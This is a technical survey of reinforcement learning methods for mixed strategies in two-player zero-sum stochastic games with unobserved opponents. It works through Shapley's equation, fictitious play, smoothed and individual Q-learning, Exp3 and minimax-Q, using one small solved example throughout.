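# Deep reinforcement learning of mixed strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with unobserved opponents

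## The game, the hidden opponent and the need to randomise

In a stochastic game, or Markov game, players act over many rounds while the state of the game changes. In each state, they choose their actions simultaneously, and these actions determine the payoffs and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time.

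Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using the payoffs from its actions. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network instead of a table of numbers. A program learning a zero-sum stochastic game usually has to randomise, and the best probabilities depend on an opponent who may also be learning. Learning is harder still if the opponent is unobserved, meaning that the learner sees the state, its own action and its own payoff, but never the opponent's action.

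In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses every round once the opponent notices and throws paper. Any other predictable sequence can be exploited in the same way. A player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability each round, breaks even on average against every opponent.

### States, strategies and value

The two players are called row and column, after the usual way of writing their payoffs in a matrix. In state s, row picks an action a and column picks an action b. Row then receives r(s, a, b), column receives −r(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b). A payoff k rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each player tries to maximise their expected total discounted payoff.

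Shapley's own version uses a positive chance of ending the game after each round instead of a discount, as *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) describes. The expected totals are the same, since a discount of 0.5 has the same effect as stopping play after each round with probability 0.5. The chance of stopping also explains why the totals stay finite. If no single payoff is larger than M in size, the expected total cannot exceed M divided by the smallest chance of stopping.

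A strategy gives the probability of each action. It is mixed if it randomises and pure if it doesn't. A strategy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would make it infinitely large, but a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the standard proof that both players of a discounted game have optimal stationary strategies, so a learner can aim for one set of probabilities per state.

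An optimal strategy here is one that guarantees a player the value of the state. This value is the number v such that row has a strategy earning at least v on average against any opponent, and column has a strategy holding row to at most v. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game all equilibria give the same value, so row can play its half of any equilibrium without knowing which one column has chosen. Row lacks this assurance in games that are not zero-sum, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs.

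### A small game, solved

One example will serve throughout. Each player has two actions, and the entries are row's payoffs.

| | Column plays first | Column plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first** | 2, and the game ends | −1, and the game repeats |
| **Row plays second** | −1, and the game repeats | 1, and the game repeats |

Suppose the players meet only once, so the game has no endings or repeats. If row plays its first action with probability x, it earns 3x − 1 on average when column plays its first action and 1 − 2x when column plays its second. Column will pick the action that gives row less, so row does best by making the two payoffs equal. Both equal 1/5 at x = 2/5, so the value of the one-shot game is 1/5. Because the matrix is symmetric, column also plays its first action with probability 2/5.

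A row player who does not randomise does much worse. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, use the term "pure-strategy maximin value" for the most that a deterministic player can guarantee. It is −1 in this game, because each row of the matrix contains a −1 that the column player can choose. Mixing is worth 1.2 per meeting.

Now bring the repeats back, with a discount of 0.5. If both players choose their first action the game ends, and any other pair returns them to the same state. (For a learner, a new play starts after each ending, so experience never runs out.) Row must now weigh what a pair of actions pays today together with what it leaves for tomorrow. Shapley's equation does this for any discounted game:

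v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′, and "val" stands for the value of the local game at s, the one-shot matrix game whose entries appear in the brackets, one for each pair (a, b). The local game contains the very values it is meant to determine, but applying the equation repeatedly, known as value iteration, leads to the same answer from any starting guess. *Independent learning in stochastic games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) explains that changing every entry of a matrix game by at most some amount changes its value by at most that amount. Each pass through the equation therefore shrinks the gap between two guesses about v to at most γ times its previous size.

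In the example only one state matters. Its local game has the entries 2, −1 + v/2, −1 + v/2 and 1 + v/2. Starting from v = 0, each pass solves the local game and puts the result back in:

| Pass | Value of the state | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.413 |
| Limit | 0.343 | 0.414 |

The limit also has an exact form. Solving the local game with v left as an unknown gives v² − 12v + 4 = 0, whose roots are 6 − 4√2 and 6 + 4√2. The larger root is about 11.7. It cannot be the value, because no payoff exceeds 2 and each round has at least an even chance of being the last, which caps the total at 4. So the value is 6 − 4√2, about 0.343, and both players choose their first action with probability √2 − 1, about 0.414. (Renault multiplies all payoffs by one minus the discount, a common convention, under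 which the same game would have half this value.)

The probability rises above 2/5 because the game is worth something to row, which gives column a new reason to choose its first action: doing so might end the game and stop its losses. Row has to choose its own first action slightly more often to remove that incentive. A row player who stuck to 2/5 could guarantee only 0.286, because column would respond by always choosing its first action. The loss is small here, but it comes entirely from ignoring future play, since 2/5 is optimal when the players meet only once.

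### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how far off they are. The usual measure is the Nash gap. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) defines it for matrix games as the amount row could gain by switching to its best reply while column's strategy stays fixed, plus the amount column could gain by switching to its best reply while row's strategy stays fixed. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. The definition for stochastic games is the same, with discounted totals in place of single payoffs.

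Suppose both players of the one-shot example toss fair coins. Row then earns 0.25 on average. Row could raise this to 0.5 by always playing its first action, and column could lower it to 0 by always playing its second. Each player would gain 0.25 by deviating alone, so the Nash gap, which is the sum of these gains, is 0.5.

Exploitability is half the Nash gap, so 0.25 in this case. It is what a worst-case opponent would win on average by playing each side half the time. Usage varies. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines exploitability for one player's strategy, as how much more than the game's value a best-responding opponent can win against it. On that definition, row's coin toss has an exploitability of 0.2 and column's has 0.3. Their average is again 0.25, but a reader comparing numbers between papers should check which definition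 each paper uses.

A strategy with a small gap is safe, but not necessarily the most profitable one available. In the repeated example, the equilibrium strategy earns row 0.343 against a column player who always plays first, whereas row would earn 2 by always playing first too. Much of the literature on learning in games is about how to reply well to a weak opponent and still play the equilibrium against one that is also learning.

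### Who sees what

Solving Shapley's equation requires the payoffs and the transition probabilities, and a learner may know neither. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, full information, a player knows its own payoffs and the transition probabilities and sees the opponent's actions. In the second, it knows neither the payoffs nor the probabilities in advance but still sees the opponent's actions. In the third, it sees only the state, its own payoffs and its own actions.

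The middle case is common in theoretical work. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for example, both players see the current state and the previous pair of actions before they move. A player who sees these pairs can learn the payoff matrix itself. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this by averaging the noisy payoffs separately for each pair of actions. In the one-shot example, the four averages converge to 2, −1, −1 and 1 however the opponent plays, provided every pair keeps occurring. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's past action frequencies, and minimax-Q, a learning version of Shapley's iteration, also require seeing the opponent's actions.

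A player who sees only its own payoffs can track just two averages, one for each of its own actions. If column plays first with probability y, row's first action earns 3y − 1 on average and its second earns 1 − 2y. At y = 0.4 both earn 0.2. If column shifts to y = 0.5, the averages become 0.5 and 0, although the game has not changed. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the general form of this average the local Q-function, or local utility. It is the expected return of a player's own action in a state, averaged over what the opponent does there. Because it depends on both the game and the opponent's play, it makes the game itself harder to learn, but a player needs only its local utilities to find its best reply.

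Sayin and colleagues describe learning under these conditions as "radically uncoupled". Their players don't know that the game is zero-sum and may not even know that an opponent exists. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) uses "uncoupled" for much the same restriction, whereas Ozdaglar and colleagues use that word for the weaker requirement that a player's updates not rely on the other's payoffs. Ito and colleagues use "informed" and "uninformed" for feedback with and without the opponent's action. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which the learner sees the opponent's actions but never its own payoffs, and has to rely on symmetry between the players' roles instead.

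### When the hidden action shows anyway

An opponent's unobserved action can sometimes be inferred from the outcome. Suppose that the payoffs in the example are exact and the row player knows the matrix. When row plays the first action, a payoff of 2 means that column played its first action, and −1 means that column played its second. When row plays the second action, payoffs of −1 and 1 also reveal what column played. In general, a player can identify the opponent's action whenever each action the opponent could have taken, combined with the player's own, leads to a different payoff or a different next state. The next state alone is sometimes enough. In the example, whether the game ends reveals column's action when row plays the first action, but not when row plays the second, because play then continues whatever column does.

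The inference is weaker if row doesn't know the matrix, even when it observes exact payoffs. Row soon learns that its first action yields either 2 or −1 and its second either −1 or 1, but it can't tell directly which payoffs in the two rows come from the same column action. The same observations would fit a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, −1), and that game is worth −1 to row because column's second action always gives row −1. Row can distinguish the two matrices by counting how often each payoff occurs, unless column happens to play its two actions equally often.

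Noise in the payoffs removes most of the remaining information about column's play. Suppose every payoff is either +3 or −3, drawn at random so that its average equals the matrix entry. Row plays its first action and receives +3. If column is playing its one-shot equilibrium strategy, this raises the probability that column played its first action from 40% to 62.5%, the most it can reach after one round. A row player who knows the matrix could still work out column's long-run frequencies from its average payoffs. A row player who doesn't know the matrix can't do this, because an average of 0.2 from its first action could come from entries of 2 and −1 against an opponent who plays its first action 40% of the time, or from entries of 1 and −0.6 against one who plays it half the time.

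A learner that knows the rules and its own payoffs may still be unable to identify its opponent's strategy. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls two opponent strategies observationally equivalent when nothing the learner could observe distinguishes them. More data does not help the learner tell such strategies apart.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, examines how much worse a learner does when it can't see its opponent's actions. The learner faces an unknown matrix, noisy payoffs and an opponent who may adapt at will, and its shortfall is the amount by which its total payoff over T rounds falls below T times the game's value. If the learner sees the opponent's actions, it can keep this shortfall to order (log T)². If it sees only payoffs, a lower bound that Zhang credits to Ito and colleagues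 rules out any general guarantee better than order √T, even within a fixed finite family of two-by-two games. For a million rounds, (log T)² is about 190 and √T is 1,000, although the constant multiplying the first figure depends on the game and could be large. But when the game has a strict pure equilibrium, so that good play needs no randomising, Ito and colleagues obtain a shortfall of order log T from payoffs alone.

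### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

Q-learning, the standard method for learning from one's own payoffs, comes from single-player problems. The learner keeps a table whose entry q(s, a) estimates the total it will earn by taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the action yields payoff r and leads to state s′, the learner moves the entry towards the target r + γ max q(s′, a′), which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the new state. With a step size of 0.1, an entry of 0 and a target of −1 give a new entry of −0.1. Ozdaglar and colleagues review the proof that, in a finite one-player problem, the table converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Some problems have too many states for a table, such as a video game in which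 each screen is a state. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind made famous on Atari games in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one estimate per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. To keep training stable, the program stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, and it computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

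Neither method was designed for games with an opponent. Renault points out that with one player, each local game has a single column, so some pure strategy is always optimal and the player can simply pick the action with the highest entry. In the example, a row player who always chooses the same action, whichever it is, can lose a discounted total of 2 to a column player who has noticed the pattern, whereas mixing would have guaranteed a gain of 0.343. The convergence proof also assumes that an action's prospects in a given state stay the same over time. When the other player is learning, those prospects change, and two independent learners can end up adapting to each other in a cycle. A deep Q-network has the further problem that its stored experience records payoffs earned against strategies the opponent may have since abandoned.

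### Games with private information

Many deep learning experiments on mixed strategies use poker and similar card games, which are hard for a different reason. In the stochastic games described so far, both players know the state but not each other's simultaneous move. In poker, players see each other's bets but not each other's cards, so part of the state is hidden.

Researchers handle hidden states with information sets. An information set groups together all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as every deal in which it holds the same cards and has seen the same bets. A strategy assigns probabilities to the actions available at each information set. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) is a recent reinforcement learning paper that uses this framework. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves, as in *Look-ahead Reasoning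 with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025). The row player can move first and the column player second, with the situations after each of row's possible moves grouped into a single information set for column, so that column still chooses without knowing what row did.

Results don't carry over as easily in the other direction. Shapley's equation works one state at a time because the value of a state doesn't depend on how the players got there, whereas the value of an information set does. The value of a pair of kings after a large raise depends on which hands the opponent would have raised with, and so on the opponent's strategy earlier in the game. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* therefore averages over the situations in an information set, weighting each by how likely it is to arise given everyone else's play. This makes poker a demanding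 test of mixed play, but usually one in which the algorithm can see every bet its opponent makes.

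## 1951 to 2006: learning from average payoffs in repeated matrix games

Fictitious play, the oldest learning method for repeated games, has each player count the opponent's past actions and choose the best reply to their observed frequencies. George Brown proposed it in 1951 as a way of computing the value of a zero-sum game. The setting is simpler than Shapley's because two players repeatedly use the same payoff matrix and there are no states to plan for. A player doesn't need to observe the opponent if it learns what each of its own actions would have earned, and by the early 2000s researchers had found methods that need even less information.

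### Fictitious play

In each round, a player works out how often the opponent has used each action so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays whichever action earns most against it. Brown conjectured that this would solve any two-player zero-sum game, as the course notes *Fictitious Play* (2025) recount, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, soon proved him right: both players' action frequencies approach equilibrium. (Brown's own version updated the tallies in a slightly different order, according to Berger (2006). In the modern version, both players update at once.)

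In the one-shot example, row does better with its first action whenever column has used its own first action more than 40% of the time. Column does better with its first action whenever row has used its first less than 40% of the time. Suppose both open with their first action, and a player facing a tie repeats its last move. Row then plays in runs:

| Rounds | Row plays | Row's frequency of first action at the end of the run |
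|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | first | 1.000 |
| 4–12 | second | 0.250 |
| 13–23 | first | 0.609 |
| 24–46 | second | 0.304 |
| 47–68 | first | 0.529 |
| 69–107 | second | 0.336 |
| 108–138 | first | 0.486 |

The frequency oscillates around 0.4 by shrinking amounts, while the runs tend to get longer. Row plays a pure strategy in every round, and only the average of those strategies approaches the equilibrium mixture. This is called average-iterate convergence. Fictitious play lacks the stronger property of last-iterate convergence here, which requires the strategies currently in use to approach equilibrium.

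*Generalised weakened fictitious play* (Leslie and Collins, 2004) builds on a modern argument for why the averages converge. The argument treats play as continuous, with the frequencies x and y drifting towards the current best replies a and b. The Nash gap is u(a, y) − u(x, b), where u is row's payoff. This is the most row could earn against y minus the least column could concede against x. As the frequencies drift, the first term changes at the rate u(a, b) − u(a, y) and the second at the rate u(a, b) − u(x, b). Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels u(a, b) and leaves minus the gap, so the gap shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. Real play moves in whole rounds and overshoots, which produces the swings in the table, but each new round counts for less in the average, so the overshooting fades.

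The cancellation depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. Berger recalls that Shapley found a non-zero-sum three-by-three game in which the frequencies never converge.

Robinson's theorem also assumes that both players use fictitious play. A column player who knows that row uses it can work out row's next move and choose the reply that makes row lose 1 in every round. Each such reply pushes column's frequency back towards 0.4, so row keeps switching. Row would have averaged about 0.2 by playing either action throughout. Baudin and Laraki (2022) point out more generally, in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, that fictitious play can earn the worst possible payoff against an opponent who replies to it at every stage.

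### Replying to an opponent one cannot see

Row uses the tally of column's actions for one purpose only, which is to compute what each of its own actions earns against column's average strategy. Because expected payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy, there is another way to get the same number. If column has played b₁, …, bₙ and ȳ is the average of those choices, then

u(a, ȳ) = (1/n) [ u(a, b₁) + u(a, b₂) + … + u(a, bₙ) ]

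An action's utility against the average strategy equals the average of its utilities against each past action. Suppose column chose its first action in 4 of 10 rounds. Row's first action would have earned 2 four times and −1 six times, or 0.2 per round. Its second action would have earned −1 four times and 1 six times, also 0.2 per round. A player with the full tally would compute the same values from 3ȳ − 1 and 1 − 2ȳ at ȳ = 0.4.

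A player who learns after each round what every one of its actions would have earned can therefore run fictitious play without seeing the opponent. In the table above, its choice in each round would be unchanged. It needs no matrix, only a running average for each of its own actions, however many actions the opponent has. This record is called an averaged utility history here. The identity also holds for weighted averages, so a player that gives recent rounds more weight is still replying to a well-defined strategy, the opponent's past play averaged with the same weights.

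Economists use the term "forgone payoffs" for what a player would have earned from the actions it did not choose. People can often observe these payoffs outside the laboratory. For example, an investor who buys one stock can look up how the others performed. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information* studies learners who receive this information.

### Equal averages do not say how to mix

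Row's two averages in the example are both 0.2, so they give row no reason to prefer either action. Every mixture of the two also earns 0.2 against a column player at 0.4. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, observe that this is true at every mixed equilibrium. The actions in use all earn the same, so a player who knows only their values has no reason to stay at the equilibrium probabilities.

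No calculation can recover row's equilibrium mixture from the average payoffs alone, because they don't contain enough information. If the second row of the example's matrix is (−4, 3) instead of (−1, 1), row's second action still averages 0.2 against a column player who plays the first column with probability 0.4, since −4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.2. The value is still 0.2, and column's equilibrium probability is still 0.4, but row should now play its first action 70% of the time instead of 40%. Row's probabilities have to make *column* indifferent, and the averages (0.2, 0.2) don't determine which probabilities do that.

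The missing information has to come from how the averages move over time, and there are two well-established ways to use it. One is to average one's own play. In fictitious play, column's switches tell row when it has overplayed an action, and the lengths of row's runs adjust until its average is right. A player who wants to use that average as a strategy must store it and then draw from it. Swenson, Kar and Xavier, in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, have each player do this gradually. At round t + 1 the player makes a best reply with probability 1/(t + 1)ʳ and otherwise samples an action from its own average, which counts only the best-reply rounds. With r between 0 and ½ the strategies actually in use converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. (Neural fictitious self-play, a later deep learning method, trains a network to store such an average.)

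The other way is to stop choosing the best action outright.

### Smoothed fictitious play

A smoothed best response gives every action some probability, and better actions more. The usual form is the softmax:

probability of a = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all of the player's actions, and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly a best reply. Maximising expected utility plus τ times the strategy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, gives the same formula.

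Smoothing removes the abrupt switch between best replies that makes fictitious play oscillate. When the column player's frequency moves from 0.399 to 0.401, a row player that always best-replies goes from never playing its first action to always playing it. With smoothing at a temperature of 0.1, the same change moves the row player's probability of playing that action from 0.49 to 0.51. In zero-sum games, smoothing also makes the strategies themselves converge, so neither player has to store an average of its own play.

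They converge to a slightly wrong place, however. Two players who are both giving smoothed best responses come to rest at the Nash distribution, where each strategy is the smoothed response to the other. In the example:

| Temperature | Row's first action | Column's first action | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 |
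| Equilibrium | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

The softmax gives two actions unequal probabilities only when their utilities differ. For row to play its first action less than half the time, that action must have slightly lower utility than the other, which requires column's probability to be a little below 0.4. For column to do the same, row's probability must be a little above 0.4. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the temperature, but a low temperature also brings back some of the abruptness that smoothing was meant to remove.

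Smoothing also helps against the column player who predicts row's moves, because column may know row's probabilities but can't know which action row will draw. Baudin and Laraki describe the resulting guarantee in terms of regret, which is how much more the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned than the player did. Smoothed fictitious play has vanishing regret per round, up to an error that depends on the amount of smoothing. Ordinary fictitious play has a regret of 1.2 per round in the losing sequence above. Baudin and Laraki also note that online learning researchers call ordinary fictitious play "follow the leader" and the smoothed version "follow the regularised leader".

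### When only the chosen action pays

So far, the row player has known what both of its actions would have earned. When the opponent is unobserved, it usually sees only the payoff of the action it took. A simple fix is to average each action's payoffs over the rounds in which the row player chose it. This works if the opponent's strategy is fixed, but the averages become unreliable if that strategy changes over time.

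Suppose the column player plays its first action 20% of the time for 100 rounds and 60% of the time for the next 100, an average of 40%. The row player responds sensibly, playing its second action in 90 of the first 100 rounds and its first action in 90 of the second 100. To remove the effect of chance, let every payoff equal its expected value.

| Row's action | Early rounds | Late rounds | Plain average | Utility against column's average |
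|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 at −0.4 | 90 at 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Second | 90 at 0.6 | 10 at −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 |

Both plain averages are far too high, and they rank the first action above the second although the two are equally good. The row player chose each action mostly when its payoff was high, so those periods dominate the action's average. This distortion grows as the row player adapts better.

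Dividing each payoff by the probability of the action that produced it corrects the problem. Row's first action earned −0.4 ten times when played with probability 0.1, and 0.8 ninety times when played with probability 0.9. The weighted sum is 10 × (−0.4)/0.1 + 90 × 0.8/0.9 = −40 + 80 = 40, and dividing by all 200 rounds gives 0.2, the correct figure. The second action also comes out at 0.2. In general, an action with probability p and utility u contributes u/p when row plays it and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution in each round is p × u/p = u, whatever p was. The calculation requires no knowledge of the opponent because it uses only row's own probabilities.

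Dividing by the probability makes the estimates noisy. A payoff of −1 from an action with probability 0.01 enters the sum as −100, and the estimates for an action that row rarely plays are right on average but far off most of the time.

### Three algorithms from Bristol

The problem with plain averages is that the opponent moves while they accumulate. An alternative to reweighting them is to have everyone move slowly. In the two-timescale algorithm of Leslie and Collins's 2002 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2003, each player keeps both a strategy π and a table of estimated utilities Q. After receiving a payoff R, it makes two updates:

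- π ← (1 − λ) π + λ × (smoothed best response to Q)
- Q(a) ← Q(a) + μ (R − Q(a)), for the chosen action only

Both step sizes shrink over time, but λ shrinks faster, so λ/μ tends to zero. For example, with λ = 1/n and μ = 1/n^0.6, the estimates move at about 250 times the rate of the strategy by the millionth round. The estimates can therefore keep up with the changing strategies, because the opponent's strategy is effectively constant over the time they take to adjust. The strategies then behave like those of smoothed fictitious play, and in two-player zero-sum games they converge to a Nash distribution with probability 1.

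Leslie's (2004) doctoral thesis at Bristol, *Reinforcement learning in games*, includes a simulation of rock-scissors-paper in which strategies cycled when players updated strategy and estimates on a single timescale, but settled when they used two.

Individual Q-learning, which the thesis also analyses, drops the separate strategy. A player simply applies the softmax to its current estimates, draws an action a from the result and updates

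Q(a) ← Q(a) + (λ / π(a)) (R − Q(a))

where π(a) is the probability with which it chose a. Leslie credits the division to a suggestion by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. An action with probability 0.1 gets a tenth of the updates that a certain one would, but each is ten times as large, so the expected change in every estimate is λ times its current error. All the estimates therefore age at the same speed. With λ = 1/n, they would be averaged utility histories in expectation, and a λ that shrinks more slowly gives recent play more weight.

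The proof that this works in zero-sum games has two stages. The updates first move the estimates towards the set of utilities that some opponent strategy could produce, since arbitrary starting estimates may lie outside it. The estimates then follow the path of smoothed fictitious play to the unique Nash distribution. The published version, *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), gives the same result, again with probability 1. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games* (2024) extends it to zero-sum games with more than two players, provided each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

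The thesis attaches one condition, that the estimates stay bounded, which matters because a single update can move an estimate far outside the range of payoffs. Suppose row starts with both estimates at 0, a temperature of 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Row plays its first action, at probability 0.5, and receives 2. The step size is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the estimate rises to 0.4, and the softmax now gives the second action a probability of only 0.018. If row then plays the second action, the step size is 0.1/0.018, or about 5.6, and a payoff of −1 moves that action's estimate to −5.6, although the lowest payoff in the game is −1. Leslie found no such trouble in practice and suggested a cap on λ as a safeguard. Bravo and Faure (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set*, divide by the probability in a similar way but never let a step exceed 1. In their model, each action also limits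 which ones may follow it (for example, a player can't go straight from rock to paper). In zero-sum games, the frequencies of play still converge to equilibrium and the average payoff to the value.

Both Bristol algorithms described so far are biased because their temperature is fixed. Leslie and Collins removed this bias in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, published in final form in 2006. They consider any process in which strategies take shrinking steps towards replies that are within ε of the best, where ε goes to zero and any random disturbances average out. The steps must have an infinite sum, but they may shrink slowly. Every such process converges to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. These processes include fictitious play, versions of it that favour recent rounds, and smoothed play with a falling temperature.

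Leslie and Collins's paper also covers a payoff-only learner, built like the two-timescale one but with a temperature that falls over time. If the temperature falls too fast, the player will stop trying some actions and its payoff estimates for them will become out of date. In round n, the paper sets the temperature to the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, divided by ρ log n, which keeps the probability of each action above a constant times 1/n^ρ. Leslie and Collins tested the learner on a two-by-two game, equivalent to a zero-sum one, whose equilibrium requires probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Over ten million rounds, the strategies spiralled in towards that equilibrium.

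This is a strong result because it gives last-iterate convergence to an exact equilibrium from payoffs alone, but convergence may be slow. With two actions, the temperature formula makes the strategy move towards playing whichever action looks better with probability n^ρ/(1 + n^ρ) in round n. The experiment used ρ = 0.1, so even after ten million rounds the target was only 0.83 on one action and 0.17 on the other. That was enough to reach an equilibrium at 2/3, but reaching one that plays an action 5% of the time would have taken at least about six trillion rounds. With the experiment's other settings, the theorem permits a ρ of nearly 0.4, which would lower that minimum to roughly 1,600 rounds but would also reduce exploration and make the estimates more out of date.

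### Learning automata

An older line of work dispenses with estimates and adjusts the probabilities directly, raising an action's probability when it succeeds. Such learners are called learning automata. *Learning Algorithms for Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (1981) proved that two of these algorithms, each seeing only its own random outcomes, reach optimal pure strategies with probability as close to 1 as desired, when such strategies exist. ("Stochastic" here refers to random payoffs in a single matrix. There are no changing states.)

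These learners have more trouble with mixed equilibria. Once an action's probability reaches zero, they never try it again, so they can get stuck on a pure strategy that isn't optimal. Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2011) discuss this weakness in *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*. One of their remedies is to bring back utility estimates, with the same division by the action's probability, and a softmax.

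Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen (2021), in *Solving Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information Using Learning Automata*, still use learning automata but keep the action probabilities from reaching 0 or 1. Each player has two actions and learns only whether it won or lost. After a win, it moves the winning action's probability a small step towards a ceiling such as 0.999, and after a loss it changes nothing. In a game with equilibrium probabilities of 0.579 and 0.737, the time-averaged strategies came within about 0.002 of equilibrium over five million rounds. When the researchers raised the ceiling to 1 in a similar run, the probabilities locked at exactly 1 after about 6.8 million rounds. Yazidi and colleagues say that an earlier scheme, which also adjusted probabilities after losses, achieved the same goal almost four decades before. They claim that theirs needs less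 tuning.

### Exp3 and the regret theorem

All the convergence results above assume that the opponent is learning by a compatible rule. Exp3, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire's *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), requires no assumption about where payoffs come from. The player rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. After each round, it divides the payoff by the probability it had given the chosen action, and adds the result to that action's running total. It then multiplies the totals by a small constant and samples its next action from their softmax, mixed with a little uniform exploration.

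Exp3 is nearly the same as individual Q-learning. The main difference is that Exp3 sums payoff estimates where Q-learning averages them. A softmax of sums is equivalent to a softmax of averages whose temperature falls as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. With Exp3's constant tuned for a million rounds and two actions, the temperature ends at about 0.002 on the rescaled payoffs, which is low enough for the strategy to react sharply to small differences. The theory does not guarantee that the strategy settles.

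The theory does guarantee that expected regret over T rounds with K actions is at most about 2.63 √(T K ln K) on the rescaled payoffs. Payoffs in the example span 3 units, so the bound for a million rounds is roughly 9,300, or 0.009 per round.

Low regret matters in zero-sum games because of a short theorem. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average play over T rounds, and let ū be row's average payoff. By the linearity identity, the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned row max u(a, ȳ) per round, so row's regret per round is max u(a, ȳ) − ū. Column's is ū − min u(x̄, b). Add the two, and ū cancels:

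row's regret + column's regret = max u(a, ȳ) − min u(x̄, b)

The right-hand side is the Nash gap of the average strategies. If both players have a regret of at most 0.01 per round, their average play has a Nash gap of at most 0.02, whatever algorithms they used and whether or not they saw each other. (For players who adapt to each other, a bound on expected regret isn't quite enough. The 2002 paper's variant Exp3.P gives one that holds with high probability.)

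The identity also explains what goes wrong when column predicts a row player who uses fictitious play. Row's regret is 1.2 per round. Column's is −0.8, because predicting row earns it more than any fixed action would have. The regrets sum to 0.4, which equals the Nash gap, since row plays its first action 0.6 of the time instead of 0.4.

Like Robinson's theorem, this one concerns averages and does not specify what the players do in any given round. It also requires the matrix to stay the same in every round. In a stochastic game, the entries of each local game's matrix change as the players revise their estimates of later states, so a running total mixes current utilities with outdated ones.

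## 1994 to 2019: why independent learners cycle instead of settling

A learner in a stochastic game has to estimate the value of the next state and decide how to mix its actions in the current one. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced minimax-Q, the first version of Q-learning to do both for zero-sum games. Minimax-Q requires the learner to see its opponent's actions. Independent learners do not use this information. They update from their own experience and treat the opponent as part of the environment, and when two of them play each other, their strategies often cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it. By 2019, theorists could explain much of this behaviour.

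### Minimax-Q

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one table entry per action in each state. Minimax-Q keeps one for each pair of actions. After a payoff r and a move to state s′, it updates the entry for the pair that the players just used:

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here α is the step size, and V(s′) is the value of the matrix game whose entries are the current estimates Q(s′, ·, ·). Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest entry in the new state instead. Solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, gives both V(s′) and the mixed strategy that guarantees it.

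In the repeated example, suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.1. Row plays its first action, column plays its second, and row receives −1. The entry for that pair moves from 0 to −0.1. With enough play, the four entries approach 2, −0.828, −0.828 and 1.172, the payoffs of the local game from Shapley's equation. Solving the linear program for these payoffs gives row's first action a probability of 0.414.

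All of this requires the row player to know b. If it knew only that it had played its first action and received −1, it could not tell which of two entries to change, except in special cases where the outcome reveals column's action.

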